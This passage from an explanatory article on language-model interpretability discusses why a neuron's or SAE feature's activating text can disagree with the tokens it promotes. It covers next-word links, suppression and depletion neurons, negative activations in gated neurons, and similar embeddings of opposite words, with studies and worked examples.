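The SAE features are in a separate table because their input test scores have a different baseline. Each cell shows the input score, then the output score, in percent. "Residual" features come from SAEs trained on the residual stream, and "MLP" features from those trained on MLP layers.

| Description based on | Gemma-2 2B, residual | Gemma-2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1 8B, residual |
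|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| Steering | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| All three, one after another | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a trade-off in which input explanations score higher on the input test and output-based descriptions score higher on the output test. This mostly holds, but for Llama's residual features, the input explanations score more than seven points higher than the vocabulary projection on the output test. The researchers also conclude that combining all three kinds of evidence works best, which is usually true for SAE features. For neurons, however, Choi and colleagues' explanations alone score highest on the input test, and the vocabulary projection alone scores highest on the output test, although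 the combined description's output score is within the margin of error of the projection's.

In the two Gemma columns, replacing the activating text with the vocabulary projection lowers the input test score by 6.5 points for residual features and 29.5 points for MLP features. The words a feature promotes therefore seem to be a much poorer guide to what activates it for an MLP feature than for a residual feature.

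An experiment on "dead" features, for which no one had found any activating text, supports the same conclusion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them from Gemma's SAEs and tried to activate them with prompts built from their output tokens, or from descriptions of those tokens. They succeeded with 62 percent of the residual features but only 9.1 percent of the MLP features. Most successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Some dead features may represent nothing, though, so a failure to activate one doesn't necessarily mean its two descriptions disagree.

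### What kind of disagreement?

Pass rates don't show how two descriptions of the same unit relate, so the researchers read both descriptions for 100 random SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. They compared each feature's input explanation with the description based on its vocabulary projection and sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | Input explanation of an example | Output-based description of the same feature |
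|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Storytelling genres, especially drama, horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Units of time, such as days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organizations or events | Self-reflection and purpose |

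In a composition, both descriptions are correct, but they cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together. The paper's main example is a feature that fires on business competition, in phrases like "only way Amazon wins this game". Its top output tokens are several spellings of "war" and its Russian and Spanish translations. A reader would call it a feature for bidding and offers based on the input explanation alone, or a feature for war based on the tokens alone. Together, the descriptions suggest a feature that promotes "war" in a business or social context, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

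The political example in the table works in the same way. In a blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the words that activate this feature most are "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and its top output tokens include "week", "day" and "year". The natural link is a phrase like "election year" or "inauguration day". (A funeral isn't usually a political event, so the input explanation is also a little too narrow.)

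An abstraction is a pair in which the output tokens refer to a broader concept than the activating text does. The boundaries between the groups are loose. For example, birdwatching isn't obviously broader than bird species, and another reader could easily have called that pair similar.

How often the two descriptions disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. The rate is 13 percent if only pairs with no clear relation count, 36 percent if compositions count too, and 59 percent if every pair that isn't similar counts. The grief neuron could belong to the 13 percent, or to the compositions if letters of condolence tend to mention smiles.

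Even the narrowest of these figures is uncertain. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 21 percent. It also describes SAE features, half of them from the residual stream, and there is no guarantee that neurons behave the same way. (What the difference between neurons and learned features implies is a separate question.)

A larger problem is that, when choosing pairs, the researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both the input test and the output test. A description that passes both predicts what activates the feature and, at least roughly, what the feature does to the text. The filter therefore favours features whose input and output sides match. It tends to remove the plainest mismatches, in which the input explanation predicts only the activations and the token-based description predicts only the output. Among Gemma's MLP features,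 only about a fifth of the projection-based descriptions passed the input test. The 13 percent may well understate how often the two sides differ.

Vague descriptions could bias the figure in the opposite direction. In the example of an unrelated pair, one description is "notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts" and the other is "self-reflection, purpose, and generalization in various contexts". Both are too broad to rule out much. Perhaps the feature has a sensible role that GPT-4o mini failed to describe from either its inputs or its outputs.

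### An older measurement, by layer

The earliest comparison is much stricter and does cover neurons. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Its MLP layers have 4,096 neurons each and no gates. For every neuron, they searched the training text for the passage that activated it most, ending at the activating token. They then checked whether the next token in the original text was the neuron's top output token.

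The two descriptions almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, up to 3.5 percent. Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004 percent for a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000, so the highest rate was almost 9,000 times chance. Random guessing is a very weak baseline, since always answering "the" would be right for roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English. But the matches they show include words such as "extratropical" and "jail", so common words can't account for all of the agreement.

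In other respects the test is strict, because it compares each neuron's top token with the next word of only one passage. One neuron's top token was "jail", and one of its activating passages ended with "sentenced to twenty days in". If the next word had been "prison", the neuron would have counted as a failure. The 3.5 percent includes only exact matches, and many of the misses may have been close.

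Geva and colleagues therefore looked at more passages for the 100 neurons whose output vectors gave their top token the highest probability. Of these neurons, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token came next in at least one of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most, but how often this happened varied widely. For a neuron that promotes "part", the token came next in 92 percent of the passages, including one that ended with "in large". For the "jail" neuron, it came next in two of the 50 passages (4 percent).

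The other 54 neurons had no match in 50 passages. These neurons have some of the most sharply peaked output-token lists in the model, so random noise at the top of the list probably doesn't explain the lack of matches. The list may fit only some of what activates the neuron. When graduate students read the top 25 passages for each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron.

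They found at least one pattern for every neuron, including those in the lower layers, where many activating passages simply ended with the same word. The near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 therefore doesn't come from a lack of recognizable inputs. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not represent words in the same way as the unembedding does, which would make their output-token lists unreliable. The low agreement there might come as much from unreliable lists as from a difference between what activates the neurons and which tokens they promote.

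### Which neurons have readable lists?

Newer models show the same dependence on depth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and improved gradually with depth. In OLMo-2, Avrahamy and colleagues found high kurtosis mainly in the middle and final layers. A survey that pools all layers will therefore mix real mismatches with token lists that don't describe the output at all.

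Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' reading and output vectors directly, without relying on the token lists. They found that neurons that write in much the same direction they read dominate the early-middle layers of 12 models. The two descriptions ought to match for these neurons, but many of them are probably in layers where output-token lists are hardest to read.

Reading vectors can also yield understandable words. Avrahamy and colleagues split gate vectors into simpler directions and tested descriptions of them, which a language model had written partly from each direction's top tokens. They used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. For Llama, 71 percent of the descriptions in layer 18 and 58 percent in layer 22 led to sentences that activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated sentences did, compared with 25 and 20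 percent of random descriptions. In Gemma, the rates were 46 and 47 percent. They split the output vectors in the same way, so a common vocabulary could be used to compare what a neuron reads with what it writes.

Nobody appears to have published a count in 2025 or 2026 of how many individual neurons have matching descriptions and how many don't. Such a count could compare Choi and colleagues' input explanations with the same neurons' token lists, but deciding what counts as a match would be harder. Geva and colleagues would count a neuron that fires on "election" and promotes "year" as a success because "year" is a word that follows "election", while Gur-Arieh and colleagues would classify it as a composition because the two words refer to different concepts.

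## When is the mismatch just a link from context to the next word?

Text about an election often continues with "year", so a neuron that fires on "election" and promotes "year" is useful to a model trained to predict the next token. The neuron's input explanation describes the preceding text and its top output tokens are words that may follow, so the two need not match. Together they form a single rule that makes a certain word more likely after a certain kind of text.

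### Why training would produce such rules

For a neuron in the last layer, we can write down how training changes the output vector. If we leave out the final normalisation, each position in the training text moves the vector by an amount proportional to:

a × (u_next − Σ p_t u_t)

Here a is the neuron's activation, and u_next is the unembedding vector of the token that came next. The sum is the average of all tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the probability p_t that the model gave each token.

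Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at many positions, and "an" follows 30 percent of the time although the model gives it only 10 percent. On average, each of those positions adds 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 times the vector for "an". The output vector therefore turns towards "an", whatever the activating text is about. (For neurons in earlier layers, the reaction of later layers complicates the formula.)

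Because the formula subtracts what the model already predicts, the list should favour words that follow more often than the rest of the model predicts. The most common next word in letters of condolence is probably "the", but if the model already predicts it at the right rate, training won't make the grief neuron promote it.

If this account is right, the promoted word should follow activating text more often than it follows other text, and ablating the neuron should make the word less likely after activating text. The comparison with other text is essential because almost any word sometimes follows text on almost any topic.

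A link like this can be real without showing up in the top excerpts. Suppose "smile" is one token in 20,000 overall but one in 500 where the grief neuron fires. It is then 40 times as common as usual, but the chance that it follows at least one of the top excerpts is only about 4 percent with 20 excerpts and about 10 percent with 50. This weakens the evidence from the 54 neurons for which Geva and colleagues found no match in 50 passages, although neurons with such sharply peaked lists ought to have a stronger link than the one in this example.

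### The "an" neuron

The best-known example is a neuron that Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found in 2023 in GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. They wanted to know how the model chooses between "a" and "an", since the choice depends on a word it hasn't produced yet. For a prompt that mentions an apple and ends with "picked", the model gave "an" a probability of 64 percent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the top prediction became "a".

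They then used activation patching, which means copying one component's activation from the apple run into the lemon run to see how much of the preference for "an" returns. If the gap is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", then:

recovery = (patched gap − lemon gap) / (apple gap − lemon gap)

A component with a recovery of 100 percent restores the whole difference. MLP layer 31, near the end of the model, had a recovery of 49 percent. Neuron 892 in that layer had a recovery of 50 percent by itself, so the rest of the layer added nothing.

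The neuron's output vector has a far higher dot product with "an" than with ordinary words, and other spellings such as "An" also score highly. One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. "An" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation increased, and almost always at the highest activations.

The texts that activate this neuron most have no common topic, but in each the neuron fires most strongly on the token just before "an". That token can be a verb, a preposition or many other kinds of word, in writing about any subject, so an input explanation based only on the highlighted tokens would seem unrelated to the output, as with the neuron that promotes years.

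The mismatch doesn't appear in the neuron's weights, because its reading vector also has a high dot product with "an", though lower than the output vector's. Miller and Neo therefore think that the neuron partly boosts a tentative prediction of "an" already in the residual stream.

It is less clear where the tentative prediction comes from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the choice between "a" and "an" to test whether a model represents a later word in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that small models fail this test, although even they produce the intended word with moderate accuracy once the correct article is in place. GPT-2 Large may therefore rely on cruder cues. In Miller and Neo's text, "an" came next about 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. (Even a well-calibrated model could fall short on this count, since "an"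 is often likely without being the likeliest word.)

### One word, several contexts

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, call a neuron a "next-token neuron" if its output vector closely matches one token. They scored each neuron by its highest dot product with any token and took the top 40 from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each of these neurons, they found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most, then cut text from the start of each prompt for as long as at least 80 percent of the activation remained.

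Next, Neo and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that activate these neurons. A head's contribution to a neuron is the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's reading vector. They called a head active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

For the neuron that promotes "as", one head was active after "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". The neuron that promotes "number" had one head for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another for identification, as in "passport number". Someone who read only that neuron's top excerpts would see music charts and passport details and might well call it polysemantic, even though it promotes a single word.

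These examples are clearer than the typical case. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use that description to classify whether the head was active on ten new prompts. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.575 for next-token neurons and 0.558 for random neurons from the same layers, a statistically significant but very small difference. GPT-4 also failed to recognize heads that were active when a phrase was repeating.

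When Neo and colleagues ablated the heads, the promoted word's probability fell more on prompts where the head was active, as the account predicts. But the drops were small, and the experiment ablated heads rather than neurons. A head's output reaches many other components, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect passed through the next-token neuron.

Context can also influence neurons much earlier in a model. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) fixed the current token as "the" and selected at least 100 first-layer neurons that were especially sensitive to the surrounding text. An explanation based only on the highlighted token would miss this sensitivity.

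### Promoting a kind of word

Some neurons promote several related words. Miller and Neo found one in layer 28 of GPT-2 Large that promotes both "though" and "however". Its activation was only a rough guide to when the model would predict "though", partly because every prediction of "however" counted as a failure.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) provides the main early evidence that such groups are common. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each of 120 output vectors from a 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from the Wikipedia-trained model of the 2020 study. They looked for patterns that covered at least four tokens. One vector's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's included "which", "whose" and "whom".

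| Share of top tokens that fitted a pattern | GPT-2 | Wikipedia-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Real output vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |

These percentages are shares of tokens, so they don't mean that 37 percent of GPT-2's neurons have a readable list. The random vectors show that people also find some patterns in noise. But the students read the tokens without context, and Geva and colleagues think the students missed patterns involving rare words or fragments.

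The next-word account works as well for a neuron that promotes a group of words as for one that promotes a single word. For example, a neuron that promotes names of drinks might fire on "she ordered a cup of" in text that hasn't mentioned a drink. But the students looked only at the output side, so their results can't show whether the words in a group follow the text that activates the neuron.

Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and forced their activations to a high value. On prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while the model's prediction of ordinary text got somewhat worse. The neurons' top output tokens were therefore a useful guide to what they do when forced on, but again the experiment doesn't show what normally activates them.

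### When the promoted word is a fragment

Models receive many words as several tokens and combine the pieces. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), they can recognize a whole word even when a typo or an artificial split has broken it into unusual pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process, called detokenization, to layer 1 of Llama2-7B. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier fragments, and the MLP layer combines it with the current fragment. They found the same two stages in twelve models, though some need up to ten layers to complete them.

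Near the output, the model needs the reverse process, retokenization, because it can produce only one token at a time. Suppose the model splits "stragglers" into "st", "rag" and "glers". A neuron that detects text about soldiers falling behind and helps predict "stragglers" has to promote "st". That is the right output, but "st" looks unrelated in a list of top tokens because it also begins "storm", "street" and many other words.

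Later tokens of a word can be even more misleading. In one model, a last-layer neuron fires on "st" and promotes "rag" as part of "stragglers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app" as part of "nappies". From the output tokens alone, a reader might guess that the first neuron relates to cloth and the second to software. A simple check is to add the promoted fragment to the activating text and let the model finish the word.

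### Newer tests of the account

Apart from the work on detokenization, most of this evidence predates 2025 and comes from small models without gates. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger, gated Llama-3.1-8B. It estimates which neurons most affected the top prediction for each of 10 million prompts, groups neurons that repeatedly mattered together, and ablates these groups on new prompts.

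One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". This reverses the relation in GPT-2 Large, where "an" is the promoted word. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". The neurons follow an ordinary rule of English, but an input explanation of "the article *an*" would look unrelated to a list of output words like "essential".

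Shilov and colleagues ablated this group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group mattered there. Ablation changed the probability of the original top word by an average of 0.42, from an average starting value of 0.57. Ablating six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

Another group of six Llama neurons promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" is coming, but not in other uses of "each". When the researchers ablated the group, the top prediction after "farmers often come together to help" changed from "each" to "their". In the older Wikipedia-trained model, Geva and colleagues found a neuron that also promotes "each", and "each" came next in 68 percent of the 50 passages that activated it most. For a neuron that promotes "line", as in "ship of the line", the figure was 84 percent. These two neurons pass the test of whether the promoted word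 follows the activating text, and the Llama group passes the ablation test.

Ablating a single neuron can fail to reveal a real link between context and the next word. On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues ablated the six "an" neurons one at a time, with most other neurons in those six layers already ablated. This made almost no difference, because the remaining five could make up for the missing one. A small effect from ablating one neuron is weak evidence against a link. The experiment also measures total effects, so it doesn't show that each neuron's own output-token list contains words beginning with a vowel.

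Ablation gives a clearer result in a model that solves number puzzles. Some of its final-layer neurons each help to fill a cell that can take only one digit. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested 1,000 boards with two such cells. Ablating the neuron or neurons for one cell lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, but barely affected the other cell. The account predicts this specific effect, though puzzle boards are much more regular than language.

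Links to the next word seem common among the groups in Llama. A language model classified 42.3 percent of the groups as serving common phrases and another 8 percent as completing words from fragments. Shilov and colleagues warn that such labels may be wrong. The groups explain at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on links the method missed, or on computation that doesn't divide into small groups of neurons.

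This account can explain the grief neuron's list only if "smile" is more common after text that activates the neuron than after other text. Otherwise, the list needs another explanation.

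## Why would a neuron promote the opposite of what it detects?

The grief neuron can promote "smile" without anything odd in its weights, even if next-word prediction can't explain it and the contradiction seems to need more explaining than an unrelated token like "Tuesday" would. The neuron may remove grief from the residual stream. Its activation may be negative, which reverses the order of its output-token list. It may raise "smile" and "sorrow" almost equally, with "smile" slightly ahead. Or it may respond to places where a text changes mood.

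### Neurons that lower a likely word

Training can produce a neuron that lowers the probability of what it detects, because earlier layers sometimes set that probability too high. Suppose a neuron fires where a year might come next, and the rest of the model gives years a probability of 50 percent there, although a year follows only 30 percent of the time. If the neuron is in the last layer, training at these positions moves its output vector, on average, in proportion to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 times the vectors for years. This is away from those vectors, so the neuron learns to make years less likely.

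Gurnee and colleagues found a family of "suppression neurons" in GPT-2, including the one that lowers years. These neurons and their promoting counterparts act on sets of tokens such as second-person pronouns and single digits. Suppression neurons are typically in later layers than the neurons that promote a set. This fits the idea that they make corrections, because a layer can correct only what earlier layers have written.

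Lowering the probability of the word just read can also improve a model's predictions, because repeats such as "the the" are rare. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) studied OPT, an older model with ReLU neurons. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the paper found neurons in OPT's early layers that detect a specific token and then suppress it. An input explanation for such a neuron would name the token at the bottom of its output list, while the top of the list could hold almost anything.

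### Six classes of gated neuron

A suppression neuron gets its name from its output alone. To tell whether a neuron removes what it detects, we have to compare its output vector with its reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze did this for every neuron in their 12 gated models. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

The table groups neurons into three rows by the cosine between the linear input and the output vector, and into two columns by the cosine between the gate and the output vector. The percentages are shares of all 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, calculated from Gerstner and Schütze's counts.

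| Linear input and output vector | Gate lies along the output vector | Gate doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment, 0.1% | Conditional enrichment, 34.7% |
| Opposite directions | Depletion, 0.2% | Conditional depletion, 3.5% |
| Neither | Proportional change, 6.8% | Orthogonal output, 54.6% |

Only the size of the cosine between a neuron's gate and output vectors matters. If we reverse both the linear input vector and the output vector, the two minus signs cancel and the neuron behaves the same. The cosine between those two vectors also stays the same, but the cosine between the gate and output vectors changes sign, so that sign has no meaning on its own.

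A short calculation shows why a negative cosine in the middle row amounts to removal. Let all the vectors have length 1. Write b for w_in · x, the amount of the detected direction in the stream, c for the cosine between linear input and output vector, and g for f(w_gate · x). The activation is g × b, so the neuron adds g × b × w_out to the stream, and the amount of the detected direction becomes:

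b + g b c = b (1 + g c)

With c = −0.8 and g = 0.5, the factor is 0.6. An amount of 2 shrinks to 1.2, and an amount of −2 shrinks to −1.2, so the neuron reduces the direction whichever way the stream points along it. With g = 2 the factor is −0.6, and an amount of 2 becomes −1.2. A depletion neuron that fires hard enough can therefore overshoot and write the opposite of what it detected. (In a real model the output vector has some other length, which changes how soon this happens.)

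Gerstner and Schütze describe 0.5 as a relatively permissive cutoff. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so an output vector of length 1 has a component of 0.5 along the reading vector and about 0.87 perpendicular to it. A depletion neuron near the cutoff therefore writes mostly in other directions, and its top tokens may come from that part of its output. The cutoff is still far above chance, since two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine above 0.07 or below -0.07.

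### How common is removal?

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 percent of neurons write along a direction that they read, and the share reaches 50 percent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen what they detect. Depletion neurons and the other classes that write along a direction they read therefore make up at most 5 percent of the model's neurons. In OLMo-7B, the two depletion classes make up 3.8 percent of neurons, so clear cases of removal can explain only a small part of all mismatches.

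Neurons are more likely to write against their input near the end of a model. In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input vector and its output vector is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. More than half of the neurons in those last layers therefore write at least slightly against their linear input, although few reach the cutoff. Some models also have a concentration of conditional depletion neurons in earlier layers, such as layer 9 of OLMo-1B's 16 layers, where they make up 17 percent of neurons.

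Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late depletion removes information that is no longer useful for predicting the next token. After the word "YouTube", for example, the stream still contains a lot of information about YouTube, but the next word is more likely to be "channel" than "YouTube" again. They haven't tested this idea by ablating the neurons. The pattern is also different in older models. In GPT-2, the neurons with negative cosines are mostly in earlier layers.

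The classes don't catch every neuron that lowers the word it detects. In layer 29 of OLMo-7B, both reading vectors of one neuron have "YouTube" as their top token. Its output vector puts "YouTube" almost at the bottom of the vocabulary and promotes "views", "channels" and the beginning of "subscribe". A reader would call this removal plus an ordinary link to the next word, yet the neuron's cosines place it in the orthogonal output class. (Gerstner and Schütze describe most of their further examples, including this one, as the result of a quick look at the weights.)

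It is easy to check whether a neuron removes what it detects. If it does, words for what it detects should be near the bottom of its output list, and ablating the neuron on text that activates it should make those words more likely. For the grief neuron, "sorrow" should be near the bottom, and ablating the neuron should raise the probability of "sorrow" after a eulogy. Finding "smile" at the top isn't enough to show removal. In the earlier example with four output vectors, the neuron that erased grief lowered "sorrow" by 2 and didn't change "smile".

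### "Review", "again" and "these"

Gerstner and Schütze looked closely at one neuron from each class, all from the last layers of OLMo-7B. They picked neurons with very clear output-token lists, so these cases show what can happen rather than what is typical.

The enrichment neuron is the simplest. All three of its vectors point towards "review", and the cosine between its linear input vector and its output vector is 0.71. It fires when "review" is already a likely next word and makes it even more likely. Its strongest activation in 20 million tokens is on the line break after an e-book's description, where the next word is "Reviews". Even for this neuron, a careless input explanation such as "line breaks on e-book pages" would seem to have little to do with the output.

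The depletion neuron's linear input vector points towards "again", while its gate and output vectors point away from it (the cosine between the linear input and output vectors is −0.85). A strong positive activation therefore requires evidence both for and against "again" in the residual stream, and it makes the word less likely. These activations often occur on punctuation just before "meanwhile" or "instead", and the strongest occurs before "Meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze think the neuron may keep the model from choosing "again" in place of these fairly similar words.

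Someone who read only the excerpts might describe this neuron as "ends of sentences before a change of scene". The connection with "again" appears only at the bottom of the output-token list.

The same neuron sometimes strengthens the "again" direction instead of weakening it. After the word "once", "again" is a plausible continuation, and the value that enters f is slightly negative. In this model f is Swish, which doesn't set negative inputs to zero as ReLU does. For an input of −1 it gives −0.27. With g = −0.27 and c = −0.85, the factor in the formula is about 1.23, so the neuron makes the "again" direction 23 percent stronger. Classifying a neuron by its weights therefore doesn't determine what it does on every input.

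The neuron for "these" belongs to the conditional depletion class, but its weights misleadingly suggest a conflict. Both of its reading vectors point away from "these", and the gate also points towards "today" and "nowadays". The neuron fires when the model's predictions include a word like "today" but not "these", and then promotes "these". This makes sense because "these days" has a similar meaning to "today". The neuron activates most strongly on "hat", in a sentence about how social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat".

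By the cosines, this neuron detects "minus these" and removes it. In terms of the text, it detects writing about the present and promotes a word that fits. Nothing in that pair of descriptions is opposite. (Its class is also a close call, since the cosine between gate and output vector is −0.4992 and misses the cutoff by less than a thousandth.)

### When the activation is negative

A gated neuron's input explanation and output tokens can match but seem to contradict each other because someone read the wrong end of the token list. In an invented example, a neuron's gate detects emotional occasions, and its linear input is positive for joy and negative for grief. Its output vector gives "smile" a score of 0.4 and "sorrow" a score of −0.5.

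| Text | Gate, after f | Linear input | Activation | Change in "smile" | Change in "sorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 3 | 2 | 6 | +2.4 | −3 |
| Eulogy | 3 | −2 | −6 | −2.4 | +3 |
| Tax form | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grief neuron fires strongly on the eulogy, yet "smile" tops its output-token list. If the neuron subtracted its output vector on the eulogy, it would promote "sorrow" and lower "smile", and the mismatch would disappear.

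Which end of a gated neuron's output token list counts as the top is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both its linear input weights and its output vector swaps the top and bottom of the list without changing the neuron's behaviour. Interpreting the list therefore requires knowing the sign of the activation.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, give a real case from Gemma 2B. They studied how the model chooses between "has" and "have" when a clause separates the verb from its subject. One attention head in layer 13 writes a signal for singular or plural along a single direction, and neurons in later MLP layers read it.

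Neuron 1138 in layer 17 fires only when the subject is plural. For a singular subject, the head's signal has a negative dot product with the neuron's gate, which keeps the neuron off. For a plural subject, the dot product with the gate is positive and the dot product with the linear input is negative, so the activation is negative. This raises the tokens at the bottom of the neuron's output list, including "avevano", "poseen" and "terão", which are plural verb forms in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron therefore detects plural subjects and promotes plural verbs, but the top of its list shows only the tokens it lowers on these sentences.

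Another neuron, number 2069 in layer 13, uses both signs. It fires positively on plural subjects and promotes "are" and "were", and it fires negatively on singular subjects and promotes "is", "has" and "was". However, when it fires negatively, it also promotes a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano".

OLMo-7B has a neuron that promotes "when" in this way. Its largest negative activation in Gerstner and Schütze's sample is −6.14 and its largest positive one is 2.67, so it most strongly promotes the tokens at the bottom of its output list. An input explanation based on the excerpts with the highest positive activations would miss the stronger negative ones.

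Choi and colleagues described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found several neurons whose two sides were related. One fires negatively on the Pacific Northwest, with excerpts about Portland, Puget Sound and houses in Kent, Washington. It fires positively on "east coast", "eastern" and a timestamp in US Eastern time. They label it "West/East coast", although one positive excerpt is about the Eastern Sierra, which is in California. Someone who compared this neuron's negative excerpts with tokens from the positive end of its output token list could easily find an apparent contradiction.

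Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They sort the simpler directions within the linear input by whether their strongest tokens are at the positive or the negative end, then combine each group with the directions from the gate to produce the two descriptions.

Negative activations are much weaker in models without gates. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can subtract at most 0.17 times its output vector. Small negative values can still matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that blocking only the negative values entering f in a small group of neurons harmed the model's grammar and predictions far more than doing the same to random neurons.

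A reader can quickly check whether the neuron's activation on each excerpt is positive or negative, then read the matching end of the token list, which is the top for positive activations and the bottom for negative ones. If the excerpts behind an explanation include both signs, each sign needs its own explanation.

### Opposites can be close neighbours

Training tends to give "happy" and "sad" similar unembedding vectors, even though the words have opposite meanings. Both words fit after "she felt very" and "it was a", but not after "the capital of". During training, each token's unembedding vector moves towards the final stream vectors at the positions where that token comes next, so the vectors of two words that appear in many of the same places move in similar directions.

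They can't be identical, because the model also has to tell them apart. As Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2026 study of sentiment, earlier work by Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activation space captures most of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. A simple picture with two coordinates then has one for "this is an emotion word" and another for its tone:

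happy = (1, 0.5), sad = (1, −0.5)

The cosine between these invented vectors is 0.6. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 0.05). It gives "happy" a score of 1 + 0.025 = 1.025 and "sad" a score of 1 − 0.025 = 0.975. "Happy" tops the list, but the neuron promotes emotion words in general. With an activation of 4, the odds of "happy" against an unaffected word grow by a factor of about 60 and those of "sad" by about 49, so the odds of "happy" against "sad" grow by only 22 percent.

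The same thing can happen on the input side. Suppose the neuron's reading vector is (1, −0.05), and the stream contains (1, −0.5) in sad text and (1, 0.5) in happy text. The dot products are 1.025 for sad text and 0.975 for happy text. If the emotional passages in a dataset differ only in tone, all the top excerpts will be sad, and the explainer will reasonably write "sadness", while the output-token list begins with "happy". The cosine between the reading vector and the output vector is 0.995, so the neuron passes on almost exactly what it detects. The contradiction arises only because each side is described by its extreme examples.

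Other output vectors give a different result:

| Output vector | Score of "happy" | Score of "sad" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.05) | 1.025 | 0.975 | Raises both |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | Raises "happy" and lowers "sad" |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 | −1.25 | Lowers both |

The last vector is the "sad" vector with its sign reversed. A neuron that removed "sad" this way would also lower "happy", but by less. "Happy" would rise relative to "sad" but fall relative to every word the neuron doesn't affect, so it wouldn't be near the top of the list. Removal puts an opposite at the top only if the neuron works on the tone coordinate, as with the output vector (0, 1).

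We can tell these cases apart by looking up the opposite word in the full ranking instead of reading only the first twenty tokens. If "sorrow" is just below "smile", the neuron promotes emotional words and there is little to explain. If "sorrow" is near the bottom, the contrast is real. The cosine between the two words' unembedding vectors measures how close the pair is in a given model, and it takes one line of code to compute.

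Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B promotes one of the words "is" and "are" and suppresses the other, even though the two appear in very similar contexts.

### Text that changes mood

Sometimes a neuron promotes the opposite of what it detects because the opposite comes next in the text. A eulogy may say that the family is heartbroken but grateful, and a review may praise the acting before it complains about the plot. In the eulogy, a neuron that detects sadness followed by "but" and promotes "grateful" is helping to predict the next word as usual. It looks contradictory only because the explanation mentions the sadness and leaves out the "but".

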